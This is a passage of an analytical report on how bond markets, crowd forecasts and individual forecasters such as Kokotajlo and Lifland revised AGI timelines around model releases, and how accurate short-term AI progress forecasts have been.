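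Andrews and Farboodi used the harder Metaculus question to sort releases into good and bad news about the speed of AI. A release was good news if the median date moved earlier around it and bad news if the date moved later. Seventeen releases counted as good news and 13 as bad. A fair coin would give 17 or more heads in 30 tosses about 29% of the time, so the crowd showed no clear tendency to move its date earlier when a new model came out. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17 good-news releases. Around the other 13, it was smaller and could easily have been chance.

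This sorting is rough because some models came out so close together. xAI's Grok 3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 were released within 11 days in February 2025, so the study classified all three using largely the same movement on Metaculus. Claude Opus 4.1 came out two days before GPT-5. The method can't show whether one of these models impressed forecasters while another disappointed them.

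It is also unclear why yields fell at all. In the study's simplest model, the average release reduced expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to a very large reduction of about 1.5 points, even though many people expect AI to raise growth. Alternatively, each release may have lowered the perceived yearly chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. But there is no obvious reason why faster AI progress would make both less likely.

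Andrews and Farboodi discuss three reasons why good AI news could lower yields without investors expecting lower growth. AI may enrich people who own shares while the households that set the price of safe bonds expect to lose out. The gains may go to wealthy people who save most of what they receive, which would increase demand for bonds. Or AI may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. Yields didn't rise around the 13 bad-news releases, possibly because those releases were still good news on other questions, such as whether human-level AI would exist before 2040.

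A second study weakens the case that yields track the speed of AI progress. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) added open models, whose weights anyone can download, and examined 23 open and 24 closed models in total. Yields on long-term bonds fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by about 0.1 around open ones. Across all releases, the effect was roughly zero.

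Metaculus forecasters revised their AGI dates similarly around open and closed releases, so different news about timelines doesn't explain why yields moved in opposite directions. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's main result. Björkegren's sample includes many more open models than theirs and ends in August 2025, but a strong relationship should appear in both samples.

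Björkegren suggests that investors may care about who will benefit from the technology. A closed model might concentrate profits in a few companies, while an open one might lead many firms to borrow to build their own systems, which would push yields up. Open and closed releases may also have coincided with different economic news by chance, which is a serious possibility with so few events. If investors are mainly responding to who gains, bond yields could move sharply without anyone changing their mind about when AGI will arrive.

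## How have forecasters who publish their numbers changed them?

Bond yields and crowd medians can move without explanation, but a few individual forecasters publish their reasons along with their predicted dates. Readers can then check whether a revision came from new evidence, a mistake in an earlier calculation, or the impression one model made. The AI Futures Project, the small research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has published the fullest record, which covers its two main forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland.

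### Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, lists the median dates both men have given for AGI over the years. The tables below add their later updates from 2026.

The group now prefers three narrower milestones to the term AGI. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. A superhuman AI researcher would let a company do without even the best human researchers. Top-expert-dominating AI matches the best human experts at virtually all mental work, and the group means this milestone when it still uses the term AGI. The milestones should arrive in that order, so a date for one can't be used as a date for another.

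| Date | Kokotajlo's median | Milestone | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Human-level AI | None recorded |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Human-level AI | None recorded |
| November 2020 | 2030 | "Point of no return" | None recorded |
| August 2021 | 2029 | AGI | None recorded |
| December 2022 | 2027 | AGI | None recorded, but he had joined OpenAI |
| February 2025 | 2028 | AGI | Colleagues' argument; pre-training slowdown |
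| August 2025 | End of 2029 | AGI | Better forecasting models; slightly slow progress |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | Top-expert-dominating AI | New forecasting model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | Top-expert-dominating AI | Faster METR trend; Claude Opus 4.6 |
| August 2026 | End of 2028 | Superhuman AI researcher | Two new forecasting methods |
| November 2026 | 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher | METR's study of Anthropic |

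Kokotajlo's forecast changed much less between 2018 and early 2020 than the 20-year drop in his median suggests. He had put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 30% and then at 40%, and the group later guessed the medians from those figures. The next 20-year drop is hard to interpret because the milestone changed to a point of no return, after which humans can no longer change the outcome. That point could come before AGI exists.

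| Date | Lifland's median | Milestone | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Transformative AI | Similar view to another forecaster's |
| July 2022 | 2050 | AGI | Had underestimated progress on two benchmarks |
| January 2024 | 2038 | AGI | Partly forgotten; probably GPT-4 |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | AGI | Partly time spent with people who expected AGI sooner |
| December 2024 | 2032 | AGI | Early model results; a high benchmark score |
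| April 2025 | 2031 | Top-expert-dominating AI | Results from the *AI 2027* model |
| July 2025 | 2033 | AGI | Model corrections; evidence that AI slowed some programmers |
| November 2025 | 2035 | AGI | Early results from a new model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2033 | Top-expert-dominating AI | Faster METR trend; impressive coding agents |
| August 2026 | January 2030 | Automated Coder | Two new forecasting methods |
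| November 2026 | 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher | METR's study of Anthropic |

### Which reasons moved them most

The largest changes, measured in years, are the least well explained. GPT-3 came out between Kokotajlo's two forecasts of 2020, but it is unclear from the record whether it changed his mind. Lifland changed his forecast by 12 years between 2022 and 2024 and no longer remembers exactly why.

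The move to later dates in 2025 is much better explained, and came mostly from repairs to the forecasting model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) compares the model published with *AI 2027* to its December 2025 replacement. With Lifland's settings, the date for a superhuman coder, a slightly harder milestone than the Automated Coder, moved from January 2027 to December 2031.

About two of those five years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The old model assumed that if AI doubled research output, progress would stay twice as fast indefinitely, although each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. It also had a bug that overstated how much AI would help researchers in that period. Slower expected growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and so did counting the computing power that experiments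 need. The last year came from new estimates of other quantities, with 0.6 of it due to time horizons growing more slowly than the group expected. Anyone who took the group's later dates as a sign that AI was slowing down was therefore reacting largely to corrected calculations.

Lifland's forecast moved less than the model's. In April 2025 he suspected that the model had unknown flaws, and he put his median for a superhuman coder at 2030, later than the model's. By January 2026 his median for the Automated Coder was early 2032. Kokotajlo's intuition favored an earlier date than the model's. He felt that full automation of coding could not be more than five years off, but he decided that his intuition was probably wrong and mostly followed the model.

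New data mattered much more in April 2026, when Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved both men's dates about a year and a half earlier. They had concluded from METR's revised task set and results from new AI models that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

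Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much each change mattered. Suppose the best model has an 80% horizon of one hour and a working year has 2,000 hours. Reaching a horizon of three working years takes about 12.5 doublings, which is 69 months at the old rate and 50 at Kokotajlo's new one, so the faster trend brings the date forward by 19 months. Lowering the target to one year brings it forward another six. The group's model is more complicated and its dates moved less than this, but the data behind the faster trend probably had about three times the effect of the impression behind the lower target.

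Kokotajlo had also written down in December what would change his mind. He thought benchmark trends were more likely than not to slow, and said he would expect AGI sooner if they kept their pace or if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026. By April the benchmark trend had continued and Anthropic's revenue was still growing about tenfold a year. This is good evidence that he wasn't just following the mood after the November 2025 models.

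He arguably broke another rule in December. He wrote that he had private information pointing to earlier dates, and that he expected his next revision to go that way. If he meant that he expected his dates to move earlier on average, he should have moved them at once, but he chose to wait one to three months for more information.

Impressions probably influence forecasters more than their lists of reasons show. In February 2025, Kokotajlo moved his forecast to 2028 and credited an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps between benchmark scores and real work. He added that the argument probably convinced him because events such as the pre-training slowdown had shaped his intuitions. Many inputs to the group's model are guesses, and a forecaster can change a guess because of an AI release without listing the release as evidence.

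A launch can also prompt forecasters to publish revisions that it didn't cause. After GPT-5 came out, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research lowered his estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. At the beginning of 2025 he had thought that models might reach eight-hour time horizons by August, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. When a reader asked whether he was reading too much into one model, Greenblatt replied in the comments that most of the change came from the rest of the year, and that the launch was just his "impetus to write up" what he had concluded. If other forecasters do the same, their revisions will cluster around launches and look like reactions to them.

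### The revision of November 2026

In August 2026 the group thought its forecasts had become more secure. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from mid-2028 to November 2027 and Lifland's from mid-2030 to January 2030, which they described as a small change. They had added two methods to their existing one, which was based on time horizons. The new methods used AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers, and all three gave similar dates. This agreement made Kokotajlo more confident, although the AI Futures Project acknowledged that its members might have chosen inputs that confirmed their views. The group also decided that its future forecasts would assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Some members had already assumed this, so it is unclear how much the decision contributed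 to the shift to earlier dates.

Twelve weeks later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that everyone in the group now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Their individual estimates of the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. The biggest reason for the change was METR's estimate, published five days earlier, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to. The group calculated that AI alone had raised the pace to 1.7 times the historical rate. In August, its model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive.

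This was a very large revision for Lifland. His August forecast implies a roughly 20% chance that an Automated Coder would exist by the end of 2027, and a superhuman researcher should take longer. Moving from 20% to just over 50% is a squared revision of more than 0.09, which is over half of the 0.16 that a rational forecaster starting at 20% should expect from all revisions combined.

Whether the report justified the increase depends on how much the group had trusted its model. Raising a probability from 4% to 50% takes a likelihood ratio of 24, which is a lot to expect from a public report from which Anthropic had removed much of the evidence. But Kokotajlo and Lifland had always said that the model might be wrong. Someone who gave the model's 4% a weight of 70%, and would otherwise have put the chance of such an acceleration at 30%, would have started at about 12% and needed a ratio of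 only about 7.5 to reach 50%.

The group's main calculation is more sensitive to METR's figure. The group took the many possible futures its model had simulated, kept those in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026, and found a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman researcher. These futures had the settings most favourable to rapid progress, so they were bound to give early dates, and if 1.7 is too high, the group kept the wrong ones. The group also tried simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. But these mostly start from data about Anthropic and would share any error in it.

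In December 2025, the group had decided that the *AI 2027* model overestimated how much AI speeds up research, and had moved its dates back partly for that reason. By the group's reading of METR's figures, that speedup was now five months ahead of the original scenario. The group was still right to fix the bug and add the missing diminishing returns, even if the corrected forecast turned out to be less accurate.

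*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that people revised too quickly. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but came to think that they provide no evidence about the step from automated AI research to AI that beats experts in every field. People who expect AGI late usually doubt that step most, because AI companies may struggle to collect data on other kinds of work. This is a strong objection to the group's 35–65% figures but a much weaker one to its date for a superhuman researcher.

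Tadepalli also doubts the large speed-ups that Anthropic's staff reported. If AI made each researcher seven times faster, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was to give up 40% of their colleagues rather than go back to GPT-5.2, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times over that older model.

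Mowshowitz had the opposite complaint about many of the same people. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he asks what they had expected METR to find inside Anthropic, given what the company had been saying for months. Anyone who expected METR to confirm those statements should have revised their forecast before the report came out. Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and worried that others were treating superintelligence that year as the default. Some people may have revised too late and others too hastily, and a few could have done both, if they ignored good evidence and then revised too far.

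### Why forecasters moved together

FutureSearch compared when 15 forecasters, including itself and the Metaculus crowd, expected most mental work to be automated. Between 2023 and early 2025, most of them moved their dates earlier. During 2025, only Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours did so, while Kokotajlo, Lifland, Wildeford, Metaculus and Anthropic's Dario Amodei moved theirs later. From January to April 2026, everyone who revised their date moved it earlier. The comparison stretches some forecasters' definitions to make them comparable. It also rounds the time each forecast was made to one of four dates, so it can't link a revision to a particular model release.

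Forecasters who see the same evidence should often revise their timelines in the same direction, so doing so isn't suspicious in itself. Whether they had different reasons is more informative. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), Rob Wiblin brought his own timeline forward by about a year, which he thought was typical. He had expected METR's trend to continue, so it played no part in the change. He was surprised by how early useful coding agents arrived, by the growth in AI revenue and by Anthropic's reports of faster research. Kokotajlo had expected the trend to slow, so its continuation was new evidence for him.

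Greenblatt revised his forecast for another reason. He had expected models' time horizons on easily checked programming work to be four times as long as on METR's tasks, but in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he estimated that they were about 20 times as long. Different results surprised different forecasters, which makes shared evidence the best explanation for the direction of the early 2026 revisions.

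The amount of agreement is a different matter, because these people influence one another. Kokotajlo moved to 2028 after hearing Lifland and Jurkovic's argument, and to the end of 2029 after a conversation with Greenblatt. In August 2026 he was still partly deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt on how fast the help from AI was growing. Learning from well-informed colleagues is sensible, but a reader who then counts each of them as a separate witness counts some of the evidence several times. A standard formula shows how much this matters:

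effective number of forecasters = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of forecasters and r is the correlation between their errors. If r were 0.5, the 15 forecasters would be worth fewer than two independent ones.

FutureSearch revised its forecast for a mixture of reasons. Its staff had worked on the forecasts published with *AI 2027* and had given the latest date for superhuman coders, 2032. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* describes the other forecasters moving towards that date during 2025 and then abruptly moving back. FutureSearch followed them part of the way in April 2026, changing its date to 2031. It cited events that resembled the *AI 2027* scenario, including Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and Claude Mythos's skill at hacking. The hacking is evidence about AI's abilities, but a dispute over a defence contract would be about as likely whether superhuman coders were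 five years away or ten.

Shared mood is the hardest explanation to test. In 2025, nearly every forecaster who revised moved their dates later, even though benchmark scores kept rising at least as fast as before. A change of mood could explain this, but several forecasters had begun the year expecting progress to speed up well beyond the trend, and the AI Futures Project was correcting its model. Both are adequate reasons to move later on their own.

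The comparison covers only people who have published at least two precise forecasts. They tend to follow AI closely, many belong to the same circles, and someone who sees no reason to revise may not publish a second forecast. The finding that everyone who revised in early 2026 moved their forecast earlier therefore leaves out people whose views did not change. The large expert panel includes such people, and its forecasts looked much more stable.

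### How the press reported *AI 2027*

When *AI 2027* came out, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI. The most likely single year can still be improbable. In a June 2025 post quoted by FutureSearch, Lifland gave only a 15–20% chance of AGI by 2027, with a median of about 2032. The median is later than the most likely year because AGI can arrive only a few years earlier than expected but many decades later.

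The numerical forecasts in *AI 2027* (2025) were easy to miss. Visitors to its website read a story and have to open the appendices to find the numbers, according to the host of AXRP's *50* (2026). In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues added a note at the top explaining that their medians were later than 2027.

News organisations nevertheless treated the group's new model as a retreat. The Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity" in January 2026. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called Kokotajlo a "Leading AI Doomsayer" who was rethinking. TechCentral.ie reported that he and his colleagues now expected autonomous AI coding in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and superintelligence in 2034.

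The AI Futures Project objected that such articles compared its old most likely year with a different kind of new result, the date its model gave when every input was set to its median. The inputs were Lifland's, but several articles presented the result as Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030. The group accepted some of the blame because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new most likely year, and its website had shown Lifland's settings by default. Some of the coverage was more careful than the headlines. The Guardian's story, which the Irish Examiner reprinted as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the group expected a longer wait.

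Ten months later the headlines reversed. The headline of 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) said a former OpenAI researcher had changed his story, though the article covered the gaps in METR's evidence. The headline of *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) said superintelligent AI might arrive "as soon as next year". Every median Kokotajlo gave from November 2020 to January 2026 fell between 2027 and the end of 2030, but someone who read only headlines would conclude that he had predicted 2027, abandoned it and then returned to it.

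## Which judgments of AI progress have been more accurate?

We can't judge forecasters' accuracy by how often they revise their forecasts. We have to compare the forecasts with outcomes, which isn't yet possible for AGI but is for many forecasts of AI progress over the next year or two. Most of these short-term forecasts made in 2021 and 2022 were far too low. Forecasts for 2025 came much closer, with some too high and others too low. Some made since then already look too low again.

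### Predictions for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the newsletter AI Digest asked people to predict where AI would stand a year later, and 421 answered. They expected faster progress than most people do. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, according to Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results.

| Measure | Value at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
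|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55%, or 72% after o3 | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
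| Americans who call computers or advancing technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The two closest forecasts were probably partly luck. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks, and two of the strongest models of late 2025 were never tested on the benchmark. The OSWorld forecast is hard to judge because OSWorld's owners changed most of its tasks in July. The Cybench forecast missed by a lot because some people expected AI companies not to report high scores, for fear that skill at hacking would invite scrutiny.

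Respondents made their biggest error on revenue. The survey's starting figure was out of date, and the true one was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure, and it grew almost fivefold. Respondents were unusually optimistic about the technology, yet they underestimated how much customers would pay for it and overestimated how much the public would worry about it.

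Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the actual result. For the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, so people judged their own uncertainty fairly well. For revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained it.

The survey happened to be open when OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024, so it is one of the few scored tests of how forecasters react to a new model. The median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30% below the eventual result before the demonstration and about 10% above it afterwards. In hindsight, the news moved the median a third further than it should have, but still removed two-thirds of the error. OpenAI may have contributed to the overshoot by reporting a score of about 25% for o3. Epoch AI, whose tests resolved the forecasting question, later measured about 19%.

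Epoch AI's analysis reports that its writer made the same mistake. In May 2025, the writer expected FrontierMath scores to be clearly above 50% by December and would have considered 75% a reasonable forecast.

### *AI 2027* at three-quarters speed

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared dozens of predictions about 2025 from the *AI 2027* scenario with what happened. They rated the pace of each measure, where 1 means it moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 0.65. By July, a preliminary update with more data had raised it to about 0.75.

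The individual results varied a lot. In the scenario, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June, but its annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. METR's 80% time horizon grew at either 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace, depending on which curve counts as the prediction, because the group had originally published a graph with an error.

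The overall figure depends as much on the averaging method as on the five months of extra data. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped related predictions before averaging them, but a plain average of all the predictions already gave 0.75 in February. They also graded their own work, although they published every prediction and result for others to check.

The scenario, published in April 2025, has AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and at 75%, between August 2027 and the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved the first range about a year later because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

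This calculation assumes that a scenario that starts late will stay late by the same proportion. By November 2026, the group judged, based on METR's study of Anthropic, that AI's contribution to research was ahead of the scenario. Since *AI 2027* describes progress that feeds on itself, its predictions for 2025 tested the least distinctive part of the scenario.

### The contests of 2021 and 2022

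In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks from forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays for accuracy. One was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the best score was then 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022, but *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the result was 50.3%. They had not expected a score that high until 2025, and even that forecast had surprised Steinhardt, who thought it too optimistic.

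Google published the winning result on the day the question closed. If it had published a day later, the best score would have been about 7%, and the same forecasters would have looked a little too optimistic about AI. When a question has a single closing date, how accurate the forecasts look can depend on when a company publishes its results.

Timing only partly explains the forecasters' errors. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, to predict the 2026 score on MATH. They gave only about a one-in-four chance that it would exceed the 50.3% Google reached in 2022. Forecasts for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were also too low, at 57% compared with an actual score of 68%. Progress was slower than expected on only one of the four benchmarks, which measured whether image-recognition systems could withstand deliberate attempts to fool them.

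Steinhardt made his own forecasts for June 2023 and did much better. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result at the 66th. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he ranks the Metaculus crowd about level with himself, followed by AI experts, then superforecasters, then Hypermind. The ranking covers two questions, and he was one of the forecasters he ranked. Because the experts and superforecasters had predicted scores for 2024, he had to judge them against Metaculus's forecasts instead of actual results. One participant in two of the contests commented that they had skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's score months before the public did.

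The experts and superforecasters came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts in 2022 about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Outcomes are now known for 38 of its 172 questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes of four AI questions an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. The least accurate forecasts were about AI reaching a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

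The experts gave the four results together a higher probability than the superforecasters did. It was about 65 times as high if the questions are treated as independent, but the experts' real advantage is much smaller because all four questions depended on how fast language models would improve. The advantage also disappeared outside AI, and across all the questions about their own fields, experts were no more accurate than superforecasters.

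These forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, but the machines captured only 0.01 million. They also expected clean hydrogen to be much cheaper than it was.

Neither kind of forecaster, taken individually, beat a formula that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was far more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the formula either. This is probably the tournament's most useful finding for someone deciding how to react to a launch, because a line through past results is hard to improve on and one impressive or disappointing model barely changes it.

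### Forecasts that 2026 overtook

In the expert panel's spring 2026 survey, respondents forecast METR's best 80% time horizon at the end of the year. The best horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos, already above the public's forecast for December and 18 minutes short of the experts'. Developers have released stronger models since, so all three medians will almost certainly prove too low.

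The experts' forecast implies a doubling about every seven months, the average pace from 2019 to early 2025. METR had since measured doublings of the 50% horizon every 89 to 109 days. If the 80% horizon grew at that faster pace, it would reach 7.5 to 11 hours by the end of 2026. The panel seems to have relied on the older trend or expected the faster growth to slow.

Another disagreement was about when AI would match the best human forecasters. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reported that the statistician Nate Silver had said 10 to 15 years and the economist Tyler Cowen one to two. By July 2026, the institute had published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Silver's range now looks far too late. Cowen may not be entirely right either, because professionals still beat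 the bots in a tournament from January to April, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results*. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander recalls that people who extend lines on graphs had long expected parity in 2026 or 2027.

### Plateau claims and forecasts of rapid change

Most statements made after a launch are too vague to score. The table includes some that were specific enough, or nearly so.

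| Claim | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, Metaculus: even odds of weakly general AI by January 2026 | The question was still open in mid-2026 | Probably too early |
| November 2024, news reports: bigger pre-training runs bring smaller gains | GPT-4.5, a much larger model, scored below o1 on the ECI | Largely right |
| November 2024, many readers of those reports: AI is slowing down | The best ECI score rose from 136 to 150 in nine months | Wrong |
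| Early 2025, Greenblatt: eight-hour time horizons possible by August | Two to four hours, depending on METR's task set | Too fast |
| April 2025, *AI 2027*: 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too fast |
| August 2025, Newport: AI may be about as good as it will get for a while | Coding agents became reliable within months. In 2026 an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and a mathematician used an Anthropic model to prove the Riemann hypothesis | Wrong |
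| December 2025, Kokotajlo: benchmark trends will probably slow | They hadn't by April 2026 | Wrong so far |

Both sides made mistakes, but claims of a plateau were generally further off. *AI 2027* was wrong about the pace of progress by a quarter to a third. Taken literally, a plateau claim predicts almost no progress, but progress came nowhere near stopping after November 2024 or August 2025. The one plateau claim that has held up was about a single training method.

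The table is also a little unfair to people who expect rapid change. They publish far more numerical predictions than their critics, so their misses are easier to find. A columnist who writes that progress may be stalling usually gives no measure or date for checking the claim.

If an event hasn't happened by a forecast's median date, that is only weak evidence against the forecast. Suppose one person gave an event a 50% chance of happening by January 2026 and another gave it 10%. If it doesn't happen by then, the odds favouring the second person's view rise by a factor of 90 ÷ 50, or 1.8. Someone who had trusted both equally would now favour the second with 64% confidence. The Metaculus crowd of 2023 probably expected weakly general AI too soon, but a single missed date can't establish that.

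Other claims cannot be scored. Karpf didn't say when his S-curve would flatten, so any amount of further progress is compatible with it. Sutskever's statement that the age of scaling was over is a judgment about which ideas will matter. Whether GPT-5 was the leap Altman promised depends on which older model it is compared with. Brockman's belief that OpenAI has reached AGI depends on how he defines AGI.

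### Do people who revise in small steps do better?

How forecasters revise their predictions can be observed long before the outcome is known, so it would be useful if it indicated their skill. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) looked for a link between revision style and skill among 515 participants in a forecasting tournament between 2011 and 2015. The 481 questions were about world politics and typically stayed open for about three months.

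The tournament scored each forecast with a penalty called the Brier score:

Brier score = 2 × (1 − probability given to what happened)²

A score of zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5. The researchers sorted people by how often and how much they revised their forecasts on some of the questions, then checked their scores on the rest.

| Style of revision | Average Brier score |
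|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 0.29 |
| Large and frequent | 0.37 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.39 |
| Large and infrequent | 0.43 |

Someone who gave 62% to the correct answer every time would score 0.29, and someone who gave it 54% would score 0.43. People who later became superforecasters and worked in teams revised their forecasts by 11 points on average, compared with 20 for the main group, and made more than twice as many forecasts per question.

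Forecasters would not become more accurate simply by making smaller revisions. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts with each revision 30% smaller, accuracy fell by up to 4%. Making revisions 20–30% larger improved it very slightly. People who moved in small steps were more accurate mainly because their first forecasts were better, which left less to correct. Frequent revisers started out no more accurate than others but improved as the question went on, and they also read more news. Re-entering an old forecast unchanged was associated with slightly worse scores.

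The recalculation suggests that people reacted a little too weakly, yet the same forecasts moved too much by the Augenblick–Rabin test. Both can be true if people revise their forecasts back and forth for poor reasons and still end up less certain than the evidence allows. Only people who made small revisions passed the test.

Atanasov and colleagues warn that making small revisions may not indicate skill in fields where single events often change everything, such as drug trials. AI research had a few such events in 2026. Lifland's revision that November was large, like those of weak forecasters in the tournament, but its size alone doesn't show whether it was a mistake. The tournament results are a stronger reason to doubt people who say nothing for a year and then reverse their views after one launch.

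### A million forecasts

Platforms such as Metaculus have a good record overall. *The knowability of the future*, a study led by Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University and published in PNAS in October 2026, examined about a million forecasts from Metaculus and the prediction markets Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold. Events that the platforms gave a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities, a property called calibration. The forecasts were already calibrated a quarter of the way through a question's lifetime, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026).

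However, the platforms overestimated the probability of events in technology, war and international relations, and underestimated it for events in elections. The technology result seems to conflict with the contests in which forecasters underestimated AI. One explanation may be that platforms often ask whether something will happen by a deadline, such as a company launching a product, and such things are often late. Steinhardt's contest asked how high a score would rise. Forecasters could easily overestimate how soon companies will launch products while underestimating how much the technology will improve.

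Good calibration is also weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it seems. If 30% of new models set a record on some benchmark, a platform that gives every new model a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help predict which ones will. The study could only include questions that had been settled, so it left out questions about when AGI will arrive.

### Accuracy about next year and accuracy about AGI

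So far, there is no sign that the people who best predict next year's benchmarks also have the best AGI dates. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the benchmarks about as well as people who expected such machines later. The later group scored slightly higher, but the difference could easily be chance. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found almost no correlation in its tournament between accuracy on short-run questions and beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

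This makes sense if people disagree about what the benchmarks mean. Erdil and Lifland could predict the same scores for next year and still differ over AGI, because Erdil thinks high scores are weaker evidence of how close it is than Lifland does. Another year of scores in line with both forecasts would not bring them closer to agreement. They would learn more from measures they forecast differently, such as how much paid work AI does.

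Even after the forecasts resolve, it may remain unclear which group was more accurate. Participants in the tournament estimated the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the odds favoring the experts' view over the superforecasters' will rise by a factor of nine. If he doesn't, the odds favoring the superforecasters' view will rise by a factor of only 99 ÷ 91, or about 1.09. Someone who had trusted both groups equally would then move from 50% to 52% confidence in the superforecasters' view.

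## How do changing forecasts affect the choice of safety work?

Nobody can yet tell whose AGI forecasts are the most accurate, but people who want to make AI safer have to choose what to work on now. Some work pays off within a year, such as testing current models for dangerous abilities or writing emergency plans. Other work takes much longer. Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026 by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists founding a research field, completing a PhD and training promising students. If AGI arrives first, much of this slower work may come too late to help.

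### A one-year project and a five-year project

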